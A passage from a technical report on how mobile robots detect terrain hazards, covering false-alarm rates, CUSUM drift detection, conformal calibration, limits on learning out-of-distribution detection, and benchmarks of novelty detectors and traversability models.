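Designers who worry about missing a hazard tend to add checks, but every check can raise a false alarm. Suppose a robot runs 20 checks ten times a second, and each run has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm when the reading is safe. That is 20 × 10 × 3,600 = 720,000 runs an hour, so the robot would average 0.72 false alarms an hour, or almost six in an eight-hour day.

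The robot should expect an average of 0.72 false trips an hour whether or not the checks are independent, but independence affects how those trips are spread over time. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false trip in an hour is 1 − e^(−0.72), or about 51%. If false trips come in bursts of ten, because one jolt upsets several sensors for a few readings, the robot will stop about once every 14 hours.

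Engineers can widen the limits to reduce false trips, but the robot will then miss more hazards. The table assumes normally distributed noise and a hazard that shifts one reading by five standard deviations.

| Limit (standard deviations) | Expected false trips per hour | Chance that one reading catches the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 1,944 | 98% |
| ±4.89 | 0.72 | 54% |
| ±5.67 | 0.01 | 25% |

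Requiring two violations in a row gives a better trade-off between false trips and missed hazards if the noise in successive readings is independent. A limit of ±3.29 then has the same one-in-a-million false-trip rate as ±4.89 on single readings. The check catches the hazard 91% of the time, but it does so 0.1 s later. However, a wheel that bounces off a stone may disturb several tilt readings in a row, and then the second violation adds little evidence.

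The one-in-a-million figure is hard to check. A sensor read ten times a second takes 28 hours to produce a million readings, and the normal distribution gives poor estimates of how often such rare values occur on ground where robots bounce and slide.

False alarms can outnumber true ones even when the false-trip rate is low. The false discovery rate is the expected share of positive findings that are false. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies it to detecting outliers among many data points. If the robot meets and detects one real hazard every ten hours, it will also raise about 7.2 false alarms in that time, so about 88% of its alarms will be false.

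### Slow drift

Some hazards develop so gradually that no single reading looks wrong. Grit getting into a wheel bearing might raise the drive force a little every minute, yet the force can stay within its normal range until the bearing is close to seizing.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations in the same direction. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes it as chiefly a way to detect gradual shifts, although it can also be good at catching sudden ones. For upward drift the formula is

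Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

where yᵢ is the latest standardised reading and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. A second sum, with the sign of y reversed, covers downward drift. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, recommends setting k to half the shift that the engineer wants to detect quickly, so k = 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

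Suppose y is the average excess drive force over each minute, with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading y | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Sum C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

No reading reaches two standard deviations, so a ±3 limit never triggers an alarm, but the cumulative sum (CUSUM) passes 5 in the eighth minute. According to SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, a CUSUM takes an average of 9.93 readings to raise an alarm after a lasting shift of one standard deviation, while a chart with fixed limits takes 43.89.

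These figures come from industrial quality control, where readings may be minutes or hours apart. A ±3 limit gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings, and a CUSUM set to a similar rate would give one about every 37 seconds at 10 Hz. Designers therefore have to average the readings over longer periods, as in the table, or raise h and wait longer for an alarm.

The sum also needs a baseline that doesn't move with the hazard. A robot that adapts by comparing each reading with the average of the past hour can miss a slow drift. If the force drifts upwards by one standard deviation an hour, that average lags only half a standard deviation behind, so subtracting k = 0.5 cancels the difference and the sum has no tendency to grow. But a fixed baseline can cause false alarms, because an hour on slightly softer soil looks just like a failing bearing.

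### Hazards that move no sensor until too late

All these repairs work only if the hazard changes some reading early enough. The crust over a cavity changes no reading until it breaks, so neither tighter limits nor a longer sum would help. A wheel then falls 20 cm in about 0.2 s. At 10 Hz, the monitor gets two readings in that time, but the robot needs 0.3 s to react.

Plausibility tests, which check whether a set of readings is physically possible, have a related weakness. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that these tests miss faults that leave the system in a physically plausible state. A robot rolling normally over a crust is in such a state, so it would pass the test.

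### Setting the threshold from data

The usual repair for badly chosen limits is to let safe driving data set them. Conformal calibration does this with very few statistical assumptions. It works with any score that is meant to be higher for stranger data, such as the largest Mahalanobis distance during a run. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a general recipe, which for a hazard monitor comes to this:

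1. Fix the score before looking at the calibration data.
2. Collect n safe runs that played no part in building the score, and compute one score for each.
3. Choose a target false-alarm rate α, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Set the threshold at the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Raise an alarm on any new run whose score exceeds the threshold.

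With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If a new safe run resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 in the combined set. It exceeds the threshold only if its score is among the five highest, which has a probability of 5%. This result holds if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 runs was equally likely, even if the scores aren't normally distributed or the score isn't a good one.

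The 5% false alarm target applies to whole runs. If engineers calibrated the threshold on single readings instead, a robot that takes ten readings a second could raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. A target of one false alarm per million readings would require at least 999,999 calibration readings, and readings taken a tenth of a second apart are far from interchangeable. Even the 5% target requires at least 19 calibration runs, because with fewer the position in step 4 is beyond the end of the list.

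The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. The true false-alarm rate for the one set they have may be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this rate, which for 99 runs has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. For roughly one calibration set in 20, the true rate is above 9%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate at every threshold, but stronger guarantees like this sometimes reduce the chance of detecting outliers.

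Robots that share a calibration set also share any chance error in the threshold set from it. If the threshold is too low, every robot in the fleet will raise too many false alarms.

### How calibration fails on new ground

A calibrated threshold can still produce very different false-alarm rates in different contexts. If 90% of runs are on flat ground and 10% are on slopes, a 5% false-alarm rate overall could mean no false alarms on flat ground and false alarms on half the slope runs. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to fix this by calibrating a separate threshold for each group of runs. But only about ten of the 99 runs would be on slopes, and a 5% target needs at least 19. Somebody also has to define the groups, and the robot may meet contexts that nobody listed.

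The guarantee can fail completely when ground conditions change, as they normally do in unstructured environments. Suppose the engineers collected all 99 runs in a dry summer. In winter, wet soil raises the score of every run. If all the safe winter runs score above the summer threshold, they all set off false alarms. The ranking argument no longer applies because a winter run is not equally likely to take each rank.

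Hazards hidden in the calibration data cause a different failure. Suppose five of the 99 "safe" runs crossed weak crusts that happened to hold, and these five got the highest scores. The alarm threshold, which is the 95th smallest score, then comes from one of the hazardous runs. False alarms on truly safe runs fall to about 1% or less, but a new crust triggers an alarm only if it scores higher than one the robot has already crossed by luck. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports experiments in which contamination often pushed the false-alarm rate well below its target and could substantially reduce detection power. If the hidden hazards score lower than safe data, contamination can instead raise the false-alarm rate.

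### Why calibration on safe runs doesn't bound misses

A low false-alarm rate is no evidence that a monitor detects hazards. Suppose a monitor's score is a random number unrelated to the robot. If the monitor is calibrated on 99 safe runs for a 5% false-alarm rate, it will raise false alarms on exactly 5% of new safe runs. It will also raise an alarm on only 5% of hazardous runs and miss the other 95%.

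Engineers have to calibrate on hazardous cases to bound the miss rate. Luo and colleagues do this for a driver warning system and a grasping robot, and need as few as 1/ε examples to keep the miss rate below ε. For a 5% miss rate, that means about 20 dangerous situations, all exchangeable with the dangerous situations to come. Misses may still be correlated. Luo and colleagues think this matters little to a driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with many vehicles. Failures were not highly correlated in the two driving datasets they checked.

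*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives 1/(N + 1) as the lowest miss rate that conformal prediction can guarantee with N unsafe examples. Its warning system for a quadcopter used 25 unsafe trajectories, so the lowest rate it could guarantee was 1/26, or 3.8%. For a hazard that nobody has met, N is 0 and the formula gives 100%, which is no guarantee. Examples of known hazards can't be used instead, because the guarantee requires them to be exchangeable with the unknown hazard, and there is no reason to think they are.

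### When a detector can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm could learn a better score from safe data alone. In their setting, an algorithm receives samples only from a familiar distribution and must then sort new inputs, some of which come from a novel distribution. Detection is learnable if, given enough samples, a single algorithm gets as close as we like to the best achievable error for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

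They proved that this is impossible, under mild conditions, if the familiar and novel data overlap. To see why, suppose a vibration sensor reports either "smooth" or "rough". Solid ground gives each reading half the time, and a crust always gives "smooth". If a share α of the ground is crust, a rule that never raises an alarm is wrong with probability α, and a rule that raises one on every smooth reading is wrong with probability 0.5(1 − α).

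If 10% of the ground is crust, staying silent is wrong 10% of the time, while raising an alarm on smooth readings is wrong 45% of the time. If half the ground is crust, the alarm is better, with an error of 25% compared with 50% for staying silent. Records from solid ground look the same in both cases, so an algorithm that learns only from those records can't determine which rule is better, no matter how many it has.

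Fang and colleagues showed that detection can be unlearnable even when no input could come from both the familiar and the novel data. The theorem assumes that the detector can flag any given input as novel and that some setting of it accepts infinitely many inputs as familiar. It also assumes a finite VC dimension (a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is), which ordinary neural networks generally have. A finite set of samples leaves gaps, and novel data may lie in them.

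For the neural networks studied, detection of separated data is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Any digital camera meets this condition, but even a 10 × 10 pixel greyscale image with 256 levels has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values, so the condition is little practical help for a robot with a few weeks of data.

The positive results need stronger assumptions. If there are only finitely many familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule is nearly the best on the familiar data and also on every novel distribution that might accompany it. Detection can also succeed when novel data always lie more than some fixed distance τ from familiar data, as with images that differ clearly in both subject and style. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility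 results to AUROC, so they hold regardless of how the threshold is chosen, and concludes that nobody should expect an algorithm that works in every case.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach somewhat more optimistic conclusions. They relax the definition of learnability so that it no longer requires a sample size stated in advance. Separation alone still doesn't make detection learnable, even with no restriction on the kind of detector. But detection becomes learnable if the novel data are at least a distance τ from the normal data, or if the two are separated and either distribution has a sufficiently smooth density. They suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks have such properties.

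If the distance τ is known, the method accepts any input within τ of a recorded safe one and flags everything else. The hard part is recording enough safe inputs. If each sensor's range is divided into ten steps, two sensors give 100 combinations to cover and six give a million, although safe driving may use only a small part of them.

Nobody can measure the distance to a hazard that has not been described. The crust may be at distance zero from solid ground in every reading the robot takes. The theorems rule out a general guarantee of detection, though they don't show that a particular detector will miss a particular hazard. They also suggest where further work might help. A sensor that measures what lies beneath the surface could separate the crust from solid ground, which further training on the old readings would not do.

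### The case for hand-set ranges

The theorems apply to detectors that learn from familiar data alone. An engineer who sets a limit by hand can also use mechanics. A stationary robot on a side slope tips over when its centre of mass passes beyond its lower wheels, at an angle θ given by

tan θ = w / (2h)

where w is the distance between the left and right wheels and h is the height of the centre of mass. With w = 0.6 m and h = 0.35 m, θ is 40.6°. Against this, a 20° limit leaves a margin of about 20°, whatever has tilted the robot.

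Such a limit needs no failure data, whereas a calibrated 5% bound on missed rollovers would need at least 19 recorded rollovers. It also doesn't depend on new terrain resembling past terrain, because a 45° tilt would overturn this robot on any hillside. Limits on motor temperature or battery voltage can also be based on physics. Most of the failures described above affect ranges based on what is usual for the robot rather than what it can withstand. A current of 8 A, for example, may be rare but harmless.

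Hand-set limits are also easy to inspect. Hodge and colleagues describe the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Somebody has to approve it before deployment. An assessor can check the rollover angle with a tape measure and a calculator, but checking a Mahalanobis limit on 20 signals requires finding out where the 190 correlations between them came from and whether they still hold. Hodge and colleagues also note a drawback of traditional safety assurance, which is that people must know most of the relevant safety facts in advance.

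The rollover limit also depends on assumptions. If the operators fit a camera mast that raises the centre of mass to 0.5 m, the tipping angle drops to 31.0°. If the robot then turns uphill at 2 m/s on a 2 m radius, the sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² lowers the tipping angle by another 10.1° to 20.9°, less than 1° above the 20° limit. But each assumption is visible in the calculation, so an engineer who knows about the mast can find the problem before the robot goes out. Limiting the speed in such turns to 1 m/s would raise the tipping angle to 28.5°.

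## Tests on recorded images: treating unfamiliar ground as dangerous

Engineers can calculate the angle at which a robot tips over, but they have no formula for what dangerous ground looks like in a camera image. The robot has to learn that from examples, and nearly all the examples it can collect are of safe ground. Novelty detectors can learn from safe examples alone. Researchers have mostly tested them on recorded images in which someone has marked the unsafe parts.

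### Why the training data contain no failures

A robot can collect safe examples by moving around, but it has to fail to collect unsafe ones. For *ForEnt*, Kirdwichai and Tarapore (2026) recorded a small four-legged robot over about 1.7 km of woodland in Southampton. Vines and other obstacles trapped it 69 times, roughly once every 25 m. Entrapment can topple and damage the robot, and a person has to step in.

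Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter (2020), in *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, point out that no set of unsafe examples can cover every kind of impassable ground, and that a classifier trained on the available ones can be confidently wrong about anything else. For example, a classifier trained only on grass (safe) and boulders (unsafe) has to put a pond in one of those two classes, and may label it safe because it is flat like the grass. Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots*, likewise consider it infeasible to collect a representative set of all possible anomalies.

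### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

Wellhausen and colleagues compared three detectors that need only safe examples. Each starts with an encoder, a neural network f that turns an image patch x into a shorter list of numbers called features, y = f(x).

An autoencoder adds a second network, f′, that tries to redraw the patch from its features. The score is the average squared error over the n pixel values:

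score = (1/n) Σ (f′(y) − x)²

The features hold too little information for the network to copy every patch exactly, so it has to learn patterns typical of safe ground. It should then reconstruct gravel accurately but make large errors on flames.

Deep SVDD (support vector data description) trains the encoder to place safe patches near a fixed point c, and the score is the squared distance from that point:

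score = ‖y − c‖²

This works poorly if there are several distinct kinds of safe ground. Suppose that after training, asphalt sits at −2 on some axis and grass at +2, with c at 0. A new kind of surface that lands at 0 would score 0, while ordinary asphalt would score 4, so the robot would rate the new surface as safer.

A normalizing flow can represent several separate kinds of safe ground, because it learns how common each set of features is among the safe patches. It is an invertible function g that converts the features into numbers with a known distribution p_Z, usually the standard normal. The score is the negative log-likelihood:

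score = −log p_Z(g(y)) − log |det(∂g/∂y)|

The determinant measures how much g stretches the space around y. For example, suppose a single feature averages 3 on safe ground, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The function g(y) = (y − 3)/0.5 makes it standard normal and stretches distances by a factor of 2. A patch with y = 3 then scores 0.92 − 0.69 = 0.23, and one with y = 4.5 scores 5.42 − 0.69 = 4.73. Without the second term, the network could improve its training score by squeezing all patches towards zero, which would make them harder to tell apart.

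### Footholds as proof of safe ground

Wellhausen and colleagues took their safe examples from places where ANYmal, a four-legged robot, had stepped. An operator steered it through a park, a forest and farmland for about 2.5 hours. Software located each foothold in the camera images and cut out a 32-by-32-pixel patch, producing 10,000 training patches without hand labelling.

The tests also needed unsafe patches. At a training site for search and rescue, the robot followed much the same path in sunshine, in rain, at twilight, on wet ground and past a controlled fire. The researchers labelled 500 unsafe patches by hand for each outing. The labels are human judgments of where the robot should not step, and nobody checked them by having the robot step there.

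The table gives the AUROC in sunshine for one version of each detector. Surface normals are the directions that parts of a surface face, and gravity-aligned depth is depth corrected for the camera's tilt.

| Input | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD | Normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.390 | 0.706 | 0.643 |
| Depth | 0.761 | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| Colour and depth | 0.639 | 0.718 | 0.846 |
| Colour, depth and normals | 0.942 | 0.543 | 0.950 |
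| Colour, gravity-aligned depth and normals | 0.945 | 0.623 | 0.951 |

The choice of input mattered much more than the choice between the autoencoder and the flow. Colour alone did badly, partly because concrete walls and asphalt streets have very similar textures. Adding surface normals brought the autoencoder almost level with the flow. The flow's final lead of 0.006 is smaller than the standard deviation between its own training runs, which was about 0.015.

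The AUROC of 0.846 summarises performance across all thresholds, but a robot has to operate at one. At the threshold where the detector using colour and plain depth missed 5% of the untraversable patches, it raised false alarms on 57% of the traversable ones. Wellhausen and colleagues call the 43% of traversable patches it accepted the true-positive rate, because "positive" means traversable in their paper.

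More varied training data improved this figure. The researchers cut the training set to 500 patches and then added 500 at a time from the new conditions. Rain and twilight images seemed to help more than extra sunshine images, even when the test images were taken in sunshine. That suggests variety matters more than quantity, but the added patches also came from the test site and the same camera model as the test images. The original 10,000 patches came from other places and another camera, so some of the improvement may come from training on images from the test site.

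The detector clearly flagged the fire, although no training image contained one. It also flagged reflections on the ground, and it flagged tall grass because the training images had only short grass. The fire was a much easier test than a dry crust over a cavity would be, because flames and black smoke look very different from ordinary footholds.

### Mist, screws and hanging cables

Screws on a floor or a cable hanging from a ceiling take up far less of an image than a fire. Mantegazza and colleagues published over 200,000 frames that include such cases. The frames come from a simulated drone in tunnels, a real drone in a factory and a small wheeled robot in university corridors. Their detector is an autoencoder that takes images of 64 × 64 pixels. A whole-frame model shrinks each 512 × 512 camera frame to fit. A small-patch model cuts many 64 × 64 patches from the full-resolution frame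 and combines their scores.

| What was unusual | Whole-frame AUROC | Small-patch AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Camera defect | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Mist | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Wet tunnel ceiling | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Hanging roots | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Water on the floor | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Dust | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Screws | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Tape across the path | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Hanging cable | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The whole-frame model averaged 0.82 over the three settings, and the small-patch model averaged 0.55. But the whole-frame model did no better than chance on screws, tape and hanging cables. Shrinking the frame reduces a screw 8 pixels wide to a single pixel, so even if the model redraws everything else perfectly, only that pixel can raise the score.

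The small-patch model scored only 0.10 for mist, meaning that it rated a normal frame as more anomalous than a misty one about 90% of the time. An autoencoder's error depends on how hard a patch is to redraw, and a small patch of mist has so little contrast that even a model that has never seen mist redraws it well. For example, a crude model that fills each patch with its average brightness would be off by 0.2 per pixel on a textured wall where half the pixels are at 0.3 and half at 0.7. In mist, those pixels might be at 0.48 and 0.52, and the error would be only 0.02. The whole-frame model detects mist because it fails to reproduce the large-scale pattern of light across the frame.

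Reversing the small-patch score would raise the result for mist from 0.10 to 0.90 but lower the result for camera defects from 0.90 to 0.10. Nobody could know which way to read the score for a hazard they had not seen.

An average can also hide how a model performs on the hazard that matters most. The whole-frame model scored 0.90 overall on the factory set. According to the 2022 follow-up by Mantegazza and colleagues, the set has 2,812 frames of mist but only 365 of tape, so the overall score mostly reflects how well the model detects mist. The tape frames amount to about 12 seconds of video at the camera's 30 frames per second.

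Per-frame scores may also understate how well a detector works as the robot approaches something. The follow-up describes a flight in which a drone stopped in front of a tape. To stop, the drone needed only one frame's score to cross the threshold in time, while the AUROC counts every frame in which a tape is visible.

### When avoiding the unfamiliar pays

With so many errors in both directions, it isn't obvious that a robot should avoid whatever its detector flags. For Mantegazza and colleagues that depends on the costs, and a ground robot should avoid odd-looking ground if the familiar way round is only slightly longer. If p is the chance of harm from going ahead, the robot should avoid the spot when

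p > cost of the detour / cost of a crash

If a detour takes 6 minutes and a crash sets work back 20 hours, the robot should take the detour whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 0.5%.

However, the detector doesn't supply p. An anomaly score measures how unusual something looks, and converting it into a chance of harm requires knowing how common hazards are. Suppose one stretch of ground in 1,000 is hazardous, and the detector flags 90% of hazardous stretches and 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 stretches, it flags 90 hazardous ones and 4,995 safe ones, so a flagged stretch is hazardous 1.8% of the time. That is well above 0.5%, so the detour is worth taking even though 98% of the alarms are false.

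If the same robot moves to a valley where all the ground is unfamiliar, the detector flags everything. A flag then gives no information about whether the ground is hazardous, so p falls back to the share of ground that is. If that share is still 0.1%, the robot should drive on under the rule. If hazards are ten times as common in the new valley, p is 1% and the robot should avoid the flagged ground. The decision depends entirely on the share of hazardous ground in the new valley, which nobody has measured.

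When no familiar path is left, the robot can avoid unfamiliar ground only by giving up the mission. If the mission is worth 4 hours, the acceptable risk of a crash rises from 0.5% to 20%, but this limit applies to the whole route. Over 100 independent stretches, a 0.1% risk on each gives a 9.5% chance of a crash, so the robot should go, whereas a 1% risk on each gives a 63% chance, so it should turn back.

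Avoiding the unfamiliar therefore makes sense for a robot that occasionally meets an odd object on well-known ground. In new terrain, the rule helps only if the robot has another way to estimate the danger, such as slowing down and testing the ground or asking a person.

### Unfamiliar but harmless

Robots still learn from safe ground in much the same way, usually with better features. For example, *I Move Therefore I Learn* (2025) combines laser and colour data into a map and scores each cell by its similarity to ground that the robot has learned is traversable. *STONE Dataset* (2026) describes the shape of the ground a robot has driven over with three features. It then uses the Mahalanobis distance to label ground beside the robot's path as potentially traversable if its features fall within a chosen region, such as the one expected to contain 95% of driven ground.

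Such methods share the problem that novelty is not the same as danger. Of the 13 kinds of anomaly in their three datasets, Mantegazza and colleagues classify five as hazards to the robot, including wet ceilings, roots and tape. Three are harmless (mist, floor mats and hanging cables), and the other five, including screws, water and people, can be either. In the factory, the whole-frame model detected harmless mist very well but hazardous tape no better than chance. The classification itself isn't settled, since the same group's earlier paper counted mist as a hazard in a test flight.

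Methods based on shape can also mistake harmless things for obstacles. In one experiment in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), a geometric method rejected passable grass and bushes and found no way through. On the same course, a learned model called WayFASTER wrongly treated a log as traversable. Making a robot cautious enough to avoid the log could make it reject the grass too.

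### Asking a person

Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Do You Know the Way?*, object that novelty detectors can reject new ground that a robot could easily cross. They use novelty to decide when to ask a person instead. Their system, CHUNGUS, relies on DINOv2, a network pretrained on large numbers of images, which summarises each camera frame as 384 numbers. It compares a new frame's summary with those of all the frames a person has already labelled and finds the nearest one. If the distance exceeds

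τ = μ + α·σ

the robot stops and asks for help. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between labelled frames and their nearest neighbours, and the designers choose α. A smaller α makes the robot ask more often.

The screen shows two marked points, and instead of outlining hazards, the person says which point is easier to drive over or that they are equal. One pair has both points in the new image, and another matches the most unfamiliar point in the new image with a familiar point in an old one. Each answer takes about 1.5 seconds. The part of the network that predicts traversability then takes about 0.1 seconds to retrain on all the answers so far.

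Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell tested this in a photorealistic simulator, with ten trials on each of five tasks in a forest, a warehouse and a parking lot by day and night. They compared it with Wild Visual Navigation, which learns from the robot's own driving.

| Method | Successes in 50 trials |
|---|---|
| Drive straight at the goal | 0 |
| Wild Visual Navigation, learning on the way | 11 |
| Laser scanner and obstacle map | 17 |
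| CHUNGUS, α = 2 | 40 |
| Wild Visual Navigation after 5 minutes of remote driving | 45 |
| CHUNGUS, α = 1 | 47 |
| Same network, trained beforehand on 4,858 labelled images | 50 |

Runs took longer with the more cautious setting. In the forest, successful runs with α = 1 took a median of 130 seconds, including 54 seconds of labelling, compared with 68 seconds for the network trained beforehand. But the robot started each run with no training labels, and in the parking lot it needed only about 20 labelled images per successful run.

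The novelty detector reached an AUROC of 0.989. The test counted images from one simulated environment as normal and images from the other three as novel, so the score shows that the detector can distinguish a forest from a warehouse. It is little evidence of whether the detector would detect a small hazard in a familiar forest. Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell used real images only to check the traversability network's predictions offline.

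Asking an operator only works when one can answer, so it can't help the aqueduct drone, which has no link to its operators. The operator must also be able to see the danger in the image. A crust over a cavity might not trigger a question, and even if it did, an operator without training in geology could judge it as safe as the ground beside it.

A robot can also keep learning without a person. COTRATE, the method in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026), updates its predictions while the robot operates, and scores ground by comparing encoded sensor data with features of smooth terrain. In experiments across three environments and two robots, the robots' paths took less effort than with existing methods. But such a score measures how far the ground departs from smooth terrain, so smooth ground that is about to collapse may still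 score well.

### Learning from rare failures

If examples of a few failures are available, a detector can use them without assuming that they represent every possible hazard. Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, trained a normalizing flow on normal corridor images and then added a penalty whenever a known anomaly failed to score at least a fixed margin above a normal image. The AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.80, and 64 anomalous frames were enough to reach 0.75. Most of the gain was on the kinds of anomaly used in training. Detection of other kinds improved only slightly, and only when training included more than six kinds.

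*GAFT* (Geo-Anchored Fine-Tuning; Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this failure to generalise. A photograph taken before a crash might show a log, leaves, shadows and a particular patch of forest, and the label "hazard" doesn't indicate which of these stopped the robot. A network trained on few examples can easily associate the label with the wrong one. GAFT first uses images without hazard labels to teach the network where to look.

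For this step, Xu and colleagues took 15,223 pairs of colour and depth images from *ForEnt*. They fitted a flat plane to the ground in each depth image and gave every point between 5 and 50 cm above it, and less than 5 m away, the weight

M = exp[−0.3(d − d_min)]

where d is the point's distance in metres and d_min is the distance of the nearest measured point. All other points get a weight of zero. If the nearest point is 0.5 m away, a branch at 1.5 m gets a weight of 0.74 and one at 4.5 m gets 0.30. The researchers then adjusted DINOv2 so that its attention, roughly the influence of each part of the image on the network's summary, matched these weights. A further penalty kept the summary close to the original network's.

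The researchers then trained a simple classifier on real failures. A wheeled rover explored a forest by probing its way forward, and they recorded a hazard when contact with an obstacle immobilised the rover and a person had to intervene. This gave 124 hazard frames from 40 runs, and 2,817 normal frames. The obstacle was a long, light-coloured log in 29 runs and a short, dark, stump-like piece of wood in 11. They trained the classifier on one shape and tested whether it recognised the other.

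Xu and colleagues measured the result with F₂, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R (the share of hazard frames caught), with more weight on recall:

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

| Method | F₂ | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Original DINOv2 with a classifier | 0.061 | 0.050 | 0.650 |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned on hazard labels only | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
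| GAFT | 0.376 | 0.358 | 0.749 |

The network fine-tuned on hazard labels alone, which had as many adjustable parameters as GAFT, scored 0.987 on the shape it had trained on and 0.014 on the other shape. A developer who tested it only on logs would have thought it nearly perfect. GAFT's figures are averages over ten training runs whose results varied widely, and the best run reached an F₂ of 0.570.

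GAFT still missed about 64% of the hazard frames. A rover sees several frames as it approaches an obstacle, about three per run here. If the misses were independent, the rover would catch an obstacle in at least one of three frames about 74% of the time. Successive frames look alike, so the true figure is probably lower.

GAFT's precision would also fall where hazards are rarer than in this test, in which about one frame in 24 contained a hazard. If only one frame in 1,000 did and the error rates stayed the same, about 94% of GAFT's alarms would be false.

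The geometric weighting is itself a small hazard model, because it assumes that the relevant objects are 5 to 50 cm above the ground. That assumption is sensible for a rover that gets stuck on wood, and it still worked when the wood had a different shape. But holes, ponds and crusts get a weight of zero, so GAFT learns to ignore them.

### When the best score did not give the best driving

Xu and colleagues leave open whether GAFT would make a rover get stuck less often. *FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues, 2026) scored four traversability models on recorded images, then used each to drive a Husky, a wheeled robot, along the same route on the same day. All four models used the same pretrained network and differed only in their training labels. One learned from images labelled by people. The others learned from records of where a vehicle had driven, and two of these extended the "safe"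 label from the vehicle's path to the rest of the same surface.

| Source of the "safe" label | AUROC on recorded images | Human interventions | Share driven autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels by people | 0.985 | 7 | 96.3% |
| Driven path, extended by outlining surfaces | 0.956 | 3 | 99.0% |
| Driven path, extended by visual similarity | 0.948 | 3 | 97.7% |
| Driven path only | 0.639 | 8 | 87.5% |

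The test on recorded images correctly predicted which model would drive worst, but not which would drive best. But each model drove only about 1.1 km, and if two models were equally good, ten interventions between them would split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time by chance. Some interventions were minor corrections at sharp turns, where the model's estimate was right but the planner couldn't find a path. The result is weak evidence that labels from driving are better, but it is a good reason not to choose between models based on a 0.03 difference in AUROC.

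A model's results on recorded images can differ from its results when driving because a recording shows only what the camera saw while someone or something else was steering. A model that mistakes high grass for a path will steer towards it, and the next images will show more high grass than any recording from the trail contains. Bonilla and colleagues also note that labels from driving depend on the vehicle that collected them. If a heavy vehicle can crush brush, the brush will be labeled safe, even for a smaller robot that would get stuck in it.

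The scores also don't measure whether a detector flags a hazard early enough for the robot to stop. A detector gets the same credit for flagging a log in a frame taken from 3 m away as from 30 cm away, although the hillside robot needs 1.6 m to stop from 2 m/s.

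## Tests of vision-language models that infer hazards from a scene

A vision-language model can probably infer from a yellow sign on a corridor floor that the floor around it is wet, whereas a novelty detector can only flag the sign as unfamiliar. The model may also recognise that a hot pan is too close to a power cable, but recognising a danger protects the robot only if it changes how the robot moves.

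### From an image to a safe region

Ravichandran and colleagues built a system called CORE that makes this connection for mobile robots. Its designers give it general guidelines, such as following pedestrian social norms, but no map and no list of hazards. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model names the objects in the camera image that matter for safety and attaches one of four spatial terms to each: ON, NEAR, AROUND or BETWEEN. In a wet corridor it might output ON(floor) as safe and AROUND(wet floor sign) as unsafe.
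2. A segmentation model, which outlines named objects in an image, finds the floor and the sign. The program enlarges the sign's outline and subtracts it from the floor.
3. Depth measurements place the safe and unsafe pixels on a map with 20 cm cells. A cell counts as safe if at least half the points recorded in it were safe.
4. The controller adjusts the robot's velocity as little as possible while limiting how fast it approaches the edge of the safe region.

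If h is the distance to that edge in metres and time is in seconds, the limit is

dh/dt ≥ −0.25h

The robot can therefore approach at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 2 m from the edge, but only at 0.1 m/s when it is 0.4 m away.

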